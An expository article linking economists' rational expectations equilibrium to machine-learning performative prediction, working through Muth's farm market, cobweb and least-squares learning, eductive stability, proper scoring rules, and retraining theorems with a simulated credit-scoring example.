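# Rational expectations equilibrium and performative prediction: stable forecasts, optimal forecasts, and forecasters that choose which one comes true

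## Forecasts that change what they forecast: the basic ideas

A public forecast can change the outcome it forecasts. If a navigation service announces the fastest road away from a concert, enough drivers may take that road to jam it. If a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts that they will probably default, the higher rate makes default more likely. Researchers call this influence performativity. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" is understood as performing an apology rather than describing one.

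Two bodies of theory deal with forecasts that change what they forecast. Since the 1950s, economists have studied forecasts that stay correct after people believe them, and this work led to the idea of a rational expectations equilibrium. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied, under the name performative prediction, predictive models that change the data later used to judge them. The two fields share much of their mathematics but use different terms.

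### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 reply

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but an economic forecast with enough authority leads people to buy, sell or invest differently. Morgenstern held that such a forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", as quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of the first American forecasters. He illustrated the problem with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in a real economy because more people are involved.

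He was right about the cause, but his conclusion does not follow from it. If people react to a published forecast, the number a forecaster would have predicted in private may be wrong once she publishes it. Some other number might still be correct after people react to it.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) examines this possibility. It distinguishes private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret and which don't affect events, from public predictions, which reach the people whose behavior they concern. Its example is the price of a commodity whose suppliers act on the price they expect. In the same year, Herbert Simon analyzed election polls, which may move voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

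Both papers rely on what is now called a response function, R, where R(p) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces p. A forecast p is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point of R, when R(p) = p, meaning that the forecast is correct after everybody has reacted to it.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every point above 50 that a published poll gives her, she loses half a point because some supporters think she has already won and stay home. Then R(p) = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.50). If a pollster publishes the private prediction of 60 percent, the candidate will get 55. If the pollster allows for the reaction and publishes 56.7 percent, the candidate will get 56.7.

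Such a number exists under quite general conditions. Suppose the outcome is any quantity between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. At p = 1 it cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since g is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, and at that point R(p) = p. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), presents the argument as a drawing exercise in which a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must meet the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 work used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, of which this result is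 the one-dimensional case.

The proof needs R to be continuous. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the announced probability is one half or less, and certain not to happen if it is higher. Then no announced probability is correct, because the graph of R jumps over the diagonal. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports an objection from the sociologist Richard Henshel, who thought that social reactions are seldom continuous and that the theorem therefore seldom applies. The objection is strongest when a single institution acts on a cut-off. When thousands of people each react at their own threshold, the total can change almost smoothly even though each individual choice is all or nothing. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even when the economy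 is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one forecast would come true. The graph of R may cross the diagonal more than once, in which case several forecasts would each come true. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) gives this as the reason economists in the 1970s found more than one solution to their models of expectations over time.

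The proof also gives the forecaster no way to find a crossing if she does not know R, as Perdomo points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). To know R, she must know how people behave and how far they will believe her, since people react differently to a forecast they only half believe. Palacio-Vera argues in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the information requirements are so demanding that a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions" therefore seems too optimistic. Morgenstern's claim of impossibility is wrong in principle, but much of his pessimism about forecasting in practice is still justified.

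A rational expectations equilibrium is a state in which people's expectations equal what happens, on average, when they act on those expectations. It is a fixed point of R, where p is what people expect, whether or not anyone has announced it.

The economist John Muth proposed rational expectations in 1961, building on the 1954 proofs, though Modigliani and Simon both came to think poorly of it. "Model-consistent" might be a better name than "rational", as Moll notes in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024), because people's expectation of a price must equal the one the economist's model generates. The definition leaves open how anyone arrives at such an expectation. Moll thinks nobody plausibly could in models with many different households, since each household would have to forecast how wealth is spread across the whole economy in order to forecast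 an interest rate.

### Stable models and optimal models

A machine-learning model usually issues a prediction for each person, based on that person's features, rather than one number about the economy. Those predictions can change people's features as well as their outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, therefore replaced R with a distribution map, D. If θ stands for the parameters of a model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before.

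Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice here, once as the thing under test and once as a cause of the test data. Two different standards follow. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every model θ in the class.

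In words, it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, with those data held fixed. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ in the class.

Here each rival faces the data that the rival itself would produce. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all.

The optimal model minimizes performative risk over the whole class, and the stable model belongs to that class, so PR(θ_PO) ≤ PR(θ_PS). The comparison holds only within a single class, so a stable model from a more expressive class can easily have lower performative risk than the optimal model from a less expressive one.

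Stability is easy to check. The model's owner deploys it, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them and sees whether the new model does any better. If it does not, the deployed model is stable, and retraining, the routine practice of fitting each new model to the data the last one produced, leaves it unchanged. Optimality is harder to check because the owner would have to know how every other model would have affected the world, and data gathered under the present model generally do not show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because what is observed there gives the owner no evidence against the model, even though a better one may exist.

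In the example of the event that flips at one half, no single forecast is stable. A forecaster who retrains under squared loss will announce 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, even though an optimal forecast exists at one half. Even when the data respond continuously to the model, a stable point can be hard to find if the model has many parameters. Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that just past that limit, computing even an approximately stable point is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm.

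Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided both obstacles by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models and requiring only that the mixture be stable on average. They proved that a learner can always reach such a mixture, however the population responds, by drawing at random from the successive models of any "no-regret" algorithm. Such an algorithm's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. For the flipping event, the forecaster can toss a coin between announcing 0.50 and announcing slightly more. The event then happens half the time, and no single forecast does noticeably better on that data. Moving the second forecast closer to 0.50 brings the mixture as close to stable as one likes.

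Stable and optimal models can differ even when both exist and R is smooth. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A visible feature X equals +1 or −1. The model announces that heads has probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ measures the real information in the feature, and ε measures the forecast's effect on the coin. The loss is the squared error. A stable model must match the probability it brings about, which requires θ = μ + εθ, or θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

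With μ and ε both equal to 0.2, and X = +1, the stable model's forecast is a 75 percent chance of heads, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The optimal model's forecast is 83.3 percent, but heads comes up 76.7 percent of the time, so the forecast is almost seven points too high. Its expected loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

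Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that separates the two effects. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the loss on today's data, and reducing it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, and reducing it is steering. When the optimal coin model replaces the stable one, the first term rises from 0.188 to 0.194, because the optimal model is a worse fit to the coin as it was before the change. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.011, which more than offsets this rise.

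In the 1954 setting, R(p) was a definite number, so a forecast that came true had no error and no other forecast could be more accurate. A stable forecast can differ from the optimal one when some error is unavoidable, because of chance or because the class of models is too simple for the world, and the forecaster can influence the size of that error.

### Paying for an honest forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to what she announced and what then happened. Let p be her announced list of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and let q be the list she actually believes. Write S(p,i) for her score if outcome i occurs, and S(p,q) for the score she expects given her beliefs. The rule is proper if S(q,q) ≥ S(p,q) for every p, so that no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower one. A standard example is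 the quadratic score,

S(p,i) = 2p_i − ‖p‖²,

where p_i is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she announced. Someone who thinks rain 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.58 if she reports 70 percent and 0.50 if she exaggerates to 90. In general the expected score equals ‖q‖² − ‖p − q‖². She cannot alter ‖q‖², which depends on her beliefs alone, so she does best by shrinking the distance between p and q to nothing.

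That reasoning takes q as given. When the forecast influences the outcome, q is R(p), and both terms change with the report. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) connects this case to the two standards for models. If the outcome probabilities are held fixed at R(p), the best report under a strictly proper rule is R(p) itself. A forecaster who is free to announce any probabilities is therefore performatively stable exactly when R(p) = p, so the learning theorists' stable point is the economists' self-fulfilling forecast. A performatively optimal forecaster instead maximizes S(p, R(p)), and the p that does this need not be a fixed point. For two outcomes, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so the coin forecaster's expected score is 0.625 for announcing the probability that comes true and 0.633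 for announcing the one that does not.

The forecaster does not always face this choice. If her loss is quadratic and she knows exactly how a policymaker will react to her forecast, she does best to correct fully for the reaction, and her forecast is unbiased. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), if she is unsure how strong the reaction will be, she can do better by accepting some bias in exchange for a less variable outcome. Someone who has to act on the forecast may not want that trade. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can draw no useful conclusion from an announced probability that may be far from the real one. But anyone who wants small errors has reason to prefer the forecast with the lowest loss, and that loss may be low because the forecast changed the outcome.

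## A farm market: rational expectations as a stable forecast

John Muth introduced rational expectations with a market for a single crop. Farmers plant one season before they sell, so they decide how much to plant based on the price they expect. They cannot store the crop, so they must sell the whole harvest at the market price. A higher price forecast leads them to plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price, just as a poll showing a candidate ahead reduces that candidate's vote when there is an underdog effect.

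Suppose farmers who expect a price of f dollars plant enough to harvest f tons in normal weather, and buyers take 240 − 2p tons when the price is p. The market clears when 240 − 2p = f, which gives p = 120 − 0.5f. Good or bad weather makes the harvest larger or smaller than planned, so the full rule is

price = 120 − 0.5 × forecast + noise,

where the noise averages zero and nobody can predict it at planting time. The response function is R(f) = 120 − 0.5f, the average price that follows when farmers expect f. Its slope is −0.5 because farmers respond to a one-dollar change in the price half as strongly as buyers do.

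The fixed point solves f = 120 − 0.5f, so f = 80. If farmers expect a price of 80 dollars, they harvest 80 tons on average, and the price averages 80 dollars. If they expect 100 dollars, the price averages 70.

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that farmers do expect a price of about 80, because their expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He meant this as a description of farmers, not advice to them. He did not think that they solve equations or all expect the same price. Their individual errors, if they are unrelated, cancel out in the total harvest. He argued that if an economist could predict the price better than farmers do, she could profit by running a farm or selling her forecasts, and that this opportunity would disappear only when the farmers' average expectation matched the theory.

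Muth concluded that a public prediction would have no substantial effect on such a market unless it contained inside information. Grunberg and Modigliani had looked for a prediction that would still be correct after people reacted to it. The farmers in Muth's model already act on such a prediction, so publishing it would not change what they do.

To compare this with performative prediction, suppose that the farmers have no opinion of their own and simply believe an agricultural office that publishes a price forecast. The office's model is a single number, f. The distribution map D(f) gives the prices that result, which are scattered around 120 − 0.5f. If the office measures its loss by the squared error, then the loss of some other forecast g on those same prices is

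Risk(g, D(f)) = (R(f) − g)² + variance of the noise.

The office cannot change the variance, so the best g is R(f), the average price. The published forecast f is performatively stable if the best g is f itself. This requires f = R(f), so the performatively stable forecast is 80, which is also the rational expectations equilibrium.

The match depends on squared loss, because the mean minimizes average squared error and rational expectations are also defined by the mean. If the office used absolute error instead, its best forecast would be the median price. The stable forecast would then differ from 80 whenever the median of the noise was not zero, for example because droughts are rare but severe.

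### Retraining and the cobweb

Suppose the office starts with a forecast of 100 and retrains. It leaves each forecast in place for enough seasons to learn the average price that results, then publishes that average as its next forecast. The forecasts are 100, 70, 85, 77.5, 81.25 and so on. Each is half as far from 80 as the one before, and on the opposite side.

Economists studied this sequence long before anyone retrained a machine-learning model. They called it the cobweb process, after the pattern made by plotting quantities against prices. In the classic version, farmers expect last season's price to continue. After a season of high prices, they plant too much and the price collapses. They then plant too little and the price recovers.

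Cobweb farmers use only the last season's price, so that season's weather affects their next forecast, and their forecasts never quite settle. With a slope of −0.5 and weather that is independent from season to season, their average squared error is four times what it would be if they always expected a price of 80.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the slope of R, so the forecasts converge if the slope is less than 1 in absolute value. In this market, that means farmers respond to the price less strongly than buyers do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general retraining theorem that limits how strongly the data may respond to the model, and here that limit reduces to the same condition.

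Now suppose that farmers respond more strongly and harvest 2.4f − 112 tons when they expect f dollars. The buyers are the same as before, so

price = 176 − 1.2 × forecast + noise.

The equilibrium is still 80 and is still performatively stable. But if the office starts at 100 and retrains, its forecasts are 100, 56, 108.8 and 45.4, each further from 80 than the last. When the forecast is 45.4, the farmers plant nothing, and the price rises to 120, the most any buyer will pay. From then on the forecasts alternate between 120 and 32. An office that started at exactly 80 would see nothing wrong, because its forecasts would be right on average every season.

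Muth doubted that real farmers behave like this. In a cobweb, farmers expect a high price when the price is about to be low, so expected and actual prices should be negatively related. The surveys he cited showed a positive relationship, although people tended to underestimate how much prices would change. Rational expectations would produce that pattern, because part of every price change comes from shocks nobody could have foreseen.

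The best-known evidence for the cobweb was the regular rise and fall of hog prices. Price peaks in a cobweb should be less than three production periods apart on average, but the economists Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler had pointed out in 1935 that the hog cycle was longer than that. Muth added that random shocks alone can produce cycles that look regular. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the length of cycles, since shocks that last for several seasons would lengthen them too. His evidence that farmers do more than expect last year's price again is therefore stronger than his evidence that they expect exactly what the theory predicts.

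### Learning from the average of past prices

The office can avoid the explosion by forecasting the average of all the prices it has seen so far. In the market with a slope of −1.2, and leaving out the noise, it starts with a forecast of 100 and sees a price of 56. It then announces 56 and sees 108.8. The average of those two prices is 82.4, and when the office announces that, the price is 77.1. Its next two forecasts are 80.6 and 80.3.

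To see why averaging works, write f_t for the forecast in season t and p_t for the price that follows. The running average obeys the rule

f_{t+1} = f_t + (1/t)(p_t − f_t).

Retraining moves the forecast all the way to R(f), which is too far if the slope is steeper than −1. Averaging moves it only a fraction 1/t of the way, and the fraction shrinks as the seasons go by. Once the steps are small, overshooting stops being a problem, and all that matters is whether each step is in the right direction. If R is a straight line with slope s and fixed point f*, then

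R(f) − f = −(1 − s)(f − f*).

When the slope s is below +1, a forecast that is too high produces an average price below it, so the next step lowers the forecast. This holds for a slope of −1.2, or even −10.

Averaging fails when the slope is above +1. The rule price = 1.2 × forecast − 16 also has its fixed point at 80, but a forecast of 81 leads to a price of 81.2, which pulls the average further from 80. A crop market can't have such a slope, because a larger harvest always lowers the price. An asset market might have one, if people buy more of the asset when they expect its price to rise.

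In the 1980s economists asked whether people using ordinary statistical methods would reach a rational expectations equilibrium. Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, studied a market like Muth's but added an observable variable that helps predict the price. The farmers in their model don't know the equilibrium, so they estimate how the price depends on this variable by regressing past prices on it, and they keep updating the estimate.

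*Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (Marcet and Sargent, 1989) treats this market as one case of a general theory. If farmers believe that the variable has a coefficient of b, their planting makes the true coefficient m + ab, where m is the direct effect of the variable on the price and a is the effect of the belief. The belief is correct when b = m/(1 − a). This is the formula for the performatively stable model of the biased coin, with m in place of μ and a in place of ε. The paper shows that the farmers' estimates converge to this value with probability one if a is below 1, and with probability zero if a is above 1.

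Their method applies to many other models. As data accumulate, each new observation moves the estimate less, and the random disturbances average out. The path of the estimates then comes to resemble the solution of a differential equation,

db/dτ = R(b) − b,

where R(b) is the coefficient that results when everyone believes b, and τ is time measured so that later seasons count for less. Only a rational expectations equilibrium can be the limit of the learning process, and the estimates can settle there only if the differential equation is stable at that point. Marcet and Sargent noted that it can be stable even when repeatedly replacing b by R(b), as in retraining, fails to converge. In a 2001 book, George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja named the conditions for convergence expectational stability, or E-stability.

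These learners run a regression that assumes a fixed relationship between the variable and the price, but their own changing beliefs keep shifting that relationship. Their statistical model is therefore wrong while they are learning and becomes right only in the limit. *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, a lecture from the online economics course QuantEcon, calls this learning about an equilibrium, as opposed to learning within one, where people start with a correct model and only fill in its details. In some models, Marcet and Sargent also had to make people ignore observations that would push their estimates too far out. The farm market needs no such narrow restriction.

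Convergence may also take too long to matter. Under averaging, the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to t^−(1 − s). This is fast when the slope is −1.2, but when it is +0.9, the number of elapsed seasons must grow about a thousandfold to halve the distance. Moll reports that Thomas Sargent likes such rules as a way to choose among equilibria but has reservations about them as descriptions of what happens in real time.

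A plain average is also a poor guide if the market keeps changing. Muth worked out the case in which every shock to supply is permanent, as a new farming technique might be. Suppose the slope is −0.5 and such a shock lowers this season's price by 15 dollars. The equilibrium price falls by only 10 dollars, because farmers will plant less next season. The rational forecast therefore moves two-thirds of the way from the old forecast to the latest price each season, which makes it a weighted average of past prices with the most weight on recent seasons. Farmers using this forecast would seem to be following a rule of thumb, but the two-thirds comes from the supply and demand curves.

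### Reaching the equilibrium by reasoning alone

Muth's model assumes that farmers expect 80 from the start, before they have any data to average. Roger Guesnerie has asked whether they could work out this price. In *Understanding expectational coordination as a major intellectual challenge*, Guesnerie (2020) points out that rational expectations do not follow from individual rationality, because expecting 80 is rational only if other farmers expect it too. A farmer who thinks everybody else expects 100 should expect a price of 70.

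His test assumes that every farmer knows the supply and demand curves, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. In the market with a slope of −0.5, ignoring the weather, no buyer will pay more than 120 dollars, so no farmer expects a higher price. The harvest therefore cannot exceed 120 tons, so the price cannot fall below 60. Every farmer can work this out, so nobody plants for a price below 60, and the price cannot rise above 90. The next steps rule out prices below 75 and then prices above 82.5. Continuing this way rules out every price except 80. Guesnerie calls such an equilibrium eductively stable.

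With a slope of −1.2, the argument does not reach the equilibrium. The price cannot exceed 120, so the harvest cannot exceed 176 tons and the price cannot fall below 32. But farmers who expect 32 plant nothing, and if nobody plants, the price can be 120. The farmers therefore cannot rule out any price between 32 and 120, the two prices the retraining office ended up alternating between. Each step of the reasoning applies R once, as a round of retraining does, so both need a slope smaller than 1 in size. Guesnerie's test is therefore stricter than E-stability, and farmers may be able to learn an equilibrium from experience that they could not have deduced.

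The gap is wider in models where people plan far ahead. *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models* (Evans, Guesnerie and McGough, 2014) proves that in a standard model of the whole economy, where households save over an unlimited future, reasoning alone never leads households to the equilibrium, whatever the model's parameters. Suppose a household suspects that the economy's capital stock will be slightly above its equilibrium level for many years. It then expects low interest rates, so it spends more now and saves less. The longer this period, the further its planned savings fall below the equilibrium level, without limit. Small doubts about the future therefore justify large departures from equilibrium, which households cannot rule out.

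Learning from data can still succeed in this model for a wide range of parameters, but the economy may first leave the range that everyone had assumed it would stay in.

### When the equilibrium is also the best forecast

So far the office has looked for a forecast that its own data would not contradict. If it wants the lowest possible loss instead, it should choose the f that minimizes its performative risk. Under squared loss this splits into two parts:

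PR(f) = (R(f) − f)² + V(f),

where V(f) is the variance of the price when the office announces f. The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the average price, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second is the scatter of prices around their average, which would remain even if the office knew that average exactly.

In Muth's market the noise comes from the weather, which does not depend on the forecast, so V is constant. The office can reduce only the first part of the error, and announcing 80 reduces it to zero. The equilibrium is therefore performatively optimal as well as stable.

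That changes if the forecast affects the risks that farmers take. Suppose that when they expect a high price they also plant on poor, dry land, where the harvest depends more on rain. To make the effect easy to see, let the variance of the price be 30 times the forecast, with a slope of −0.5 as before. At the equilibrium of 80 the first part of the loss is zero and the variance is 2,400. The performative risk of any forecast is

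PR(f) = (120 − 1.5f)² + 30f = 2.25(f − 80)² + 30f.

Setting the derivative 4.5(f − 80) + 30 to zero gives f = 73.3. If the office announces 73.3, the price averages 83.3, so the forecast is 10 dollars too low on average. This error adds 100 to the loss, but the variance falls to 2,200. The total loss is 2,300, compared with 2,400 at the equilibrium.

The office gains only because announcing 73.3 persuades farmers to leave the risky land unused. On the prices that follow an announcement of 80, a forecast of 73.3 would have a loss of about 2,444, which is worse than the 2,400 for 80 itself. But announcing 73.3 changes those prices, which lowers the loss by about 144.

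This optimal forecast is not stable. An office that announced 73.3 and then retrained would see prices averaging 83.3 and raise its forecast. To keep announcing 73.3, it would have to commit to a forecast that was too low according to its own data.

After a few seasons, farmers could notice that prices are about 10 dollars above the forecast, and a farmer who corrected for this would plant more and earn more. Once enough of them did so, R would no longer describe how the market responds to an announcement. If the farmers eventually came to expect 80 whatever the office published, the office would have no influence left, and its best forecast would be 80 again. The difference between the stable forecast and the optimal one therefore lasts only while farmers believe the office's forecasts. Muth's claim that public predictions have no substantial effect amounts to saying that farmers do not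 believe such forecasts for long.

Constant variance is a natural assumption for prices, but it cannot hold for forecasts of whether an event will happen. An event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so a forecast that changes the probability normally changes the variance too. This is why the stable and optimal models of the biased coin differed, even though each could describe the coin perfectly well.

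### Can people form such expectations?

Moll's objection, that no household could forecast how wealth is spread across a whole economy, concerns models far more complicated than Muth's simple market. Households in those models can't rely on today's interest rate instead, because two economies with the same rate today can have different rates tomorrow if wealth is spread differently. Describing that spread in a computer model might take 100,000 numbers. Economists have trouble solving the resulting equations even with the most advanced methods, so Moll doubts that ordinary households and firms solve them.

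The complaint is older than Muth's theory. Moll quotes Morgenstern, who in 1935 objected to assuming perfect foresight because of "the improbably high demands placed on the intellectual capacity of economic agents".

Muth said that he was not describing anybody's calculations, and the learning models show how this could be true. A farmer who averages past prices ends up expecting 80 without needing to know about supply, demand or other farmers' plans. This is a good answer to Moll in the farm market, because the equilibrium is a single number, farmers can learn it from past prices, and the slope of R is below +1, so the averaging converges.

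Learning is a weaker answer for the economies that Moll has in mind. A forecasting rule that a household could plausibly use would leave out nearly everything about how wealth is distributed, so it could not converge to rational expectations however long the household kept learning. Moll suggests that it might converge instead to a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which people use a forecasting rule that is too simple for the world but is the best rule of its kind for the prices that result when everyone uses it. Under squared loss, this rule is a performatively stable model from a limited class. Learning can therefore explain how people come to hold forecasts that their experience gives them no reason to change, but it doesn't show that those forecasts are as good as the ones Muth's theory assumes.

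Moll would replace rational expectations with the assumption that people forecast prices directly, for instance from past prices. He sets three conditions for any replacement. Economists must be able to compute the model, its expectations must agree with survey findings, and those expectations must respond when policy changes but should stay close to how prices behave in familiar conditions. His candidates include least-squares learning and reinforcement learning, in which simulated households learn by trial and error which decisions work well. Moll (2026), in *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, distinguishes using reinforcement learning to compute equilibria from using it to model how people learn.

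The third condition keeps part of Muth's idea, since it requires expectations to be approximately right where people have had enough experience. When the farm market's variance was constant, the office could announce any number, including the exact average price, and no other announcement could do better. A forecaster restricted to a limited rule does not have that guarantee.

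## A lender that retrains: where stable and optimal models part

The agricultural office in the farm market published one number, and farmers reacted only by planting more or less. Loan applicants can react to a lender's scoring model in more complicated ways. The model combines many features, such as age, income and the number of open credit lines, and applicants who learn what raises their score can change some of these. Someone who closes two credit lines may look safer without being any more likely to repay. When many people do this, the patterns in the lender's old data stop holding. The lender then fits a new model to recent applicants, and the next applicants adapt to that one.

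Perdomo and colleagues used this case to ask whether such a cycle ends, and whether the model it ends with is a good one.

### When retraining converges

Their answer depends on three constants. The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

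The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the loss's minimum curvature. The loss gets steeper by at least γ for each unit the parameters move away from their best values.

By the retraining theorem, if ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

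The proof compares two lenders, one that has deployed θ and one that has deployed φ. Write G(θ) and G(φ) for the models they fit to the resulting data. On the data from φ, the expected loss is flat at G(φ), because that is its lowest point. Now replace those data with the data from θ. The data points move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ on average, so the slope at G(φ) becomes at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But on the data from θ the loss is flat at G(θ), and it gets steeper by at least γ per unit of distance from there. The slope at G(φ) is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Putting the two limits together gives

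‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that refitting leaves exactly one model unchanged and that every sequence of refits converges to it. The retraining theorem guarantees uniqueness and convergence, which the 1954 proofs did not, but it assumes more about the response.

The farm office used squared loss, so β and γ both equal 2, and ε is the size of the slope of R. This makes the condition the same as the one for the cobweb to converge.

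Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped:

- **Strong convexity.** Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the model cause the outcome y = εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best reply to a positive y is −1 and the best reply to a negative y is 1. Zero is a stable point, but a lender that starts anywhere else will alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.
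- **Smoothness.** If the loss has a sharp kink, each refit can jump to the kink, whose position depends on the data. In their example the model alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), so a weaker response makes the swings wider.
- **Low sensitivity.** Under squared loss with y = 1 + εθ, there is no stable point when ε = 1. When ε is larger there is one, but retraining moves away from it.

A loss that is convex but not strongly convex can prevent retraining from ever settling, whereas in ordinary machine learning it usually just slows training. Lenders can raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters. The penalty also pulls the forecasts for different applicants closer together, so a heavy penalty produces a stable model that barely distinguishes between them.

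A lender could also adjust its model by a small step each round instead of refitting it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why this works under the same condition, ε < γ/β, if the steps are small enough. The slope computed on today's data differs from the slope on the stable model's data by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model. The correct slope is at least γ times that distance. Since εβ < γ, the error is too small to reverse the step. The farm office's running average converged even at a slope of −1.2, outside this range, because the error there pushed the forecast toward the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover that case because ε measures only the size of the response, not its direction.

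Convergence can also take years. If εβ/γ is 0.9, seven rounds of retraining are guaranteed to at least halve the distance to the stable model. For a lender that has to wait two years to see who defaults, seven rounds take 14 years.

### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit-scoring data set from the competition website Kaggle. They used ten features for each of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. The lender fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and penalized large weights.

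The data recorded no reactions to a model, so they had to assume some. They let applicants change three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. Each applicant wanted a low predicted probability of default, but changing a feature had a cost that rose with the square of the change. The best choice for an applicant was then

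new feature = old feature − ε × (the model's weight on that feature),

where ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem. With ε = 1 and a weight of 0.5, for example, everyone would lower that feature by half a standard deviation. Whether a person defaulted did not change.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a smaller version with two features, it ended near the performatively optimal model at a low ε and oscillated at a high one. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary here. The penalty set γ to about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested for full retraining, only 0.01 was that low. When the lender took single steps instead, none of the values tested satisfied the condition proved for that method, but it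 still converged at the small ones.

The simulation shows that retraining can work under conditions the proof doesn't cover, but not that it would work for a real lender. It assumes that all applicants change their records by the same amount. This lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a lender could undo the effect by moving its cut-off. Real applicants differ in how easily they can change their records, and few of them know a model's weights.

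Better evidence would require a lender to deploy many models and record how applicants responded to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map this way. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and, in some settings, unethical, and it would cover only the models the lender had tried. Researchers have mostly added an invented reaction to real data instead, as in the credit simulation.

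### Learning from a sample of applicants

The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the whole distribution after each round. With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining ends up close to the stable model, and the number of applicants their proof requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied how well a model will work in a whole population when the people in the sample have themselves reacted to it. For example, a lender might try out a model in one region before using it nationwide. They proved limits on how much worse the model could do outside the sample. These limits get looser as the share of people in the sample who reacted goes up, so a lender that changes more of its applicants can be less sure of what it learns from them. In the worst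 case, the people in the sample react in ways that make the forecasts come true, while the rest of the population does the opposite.

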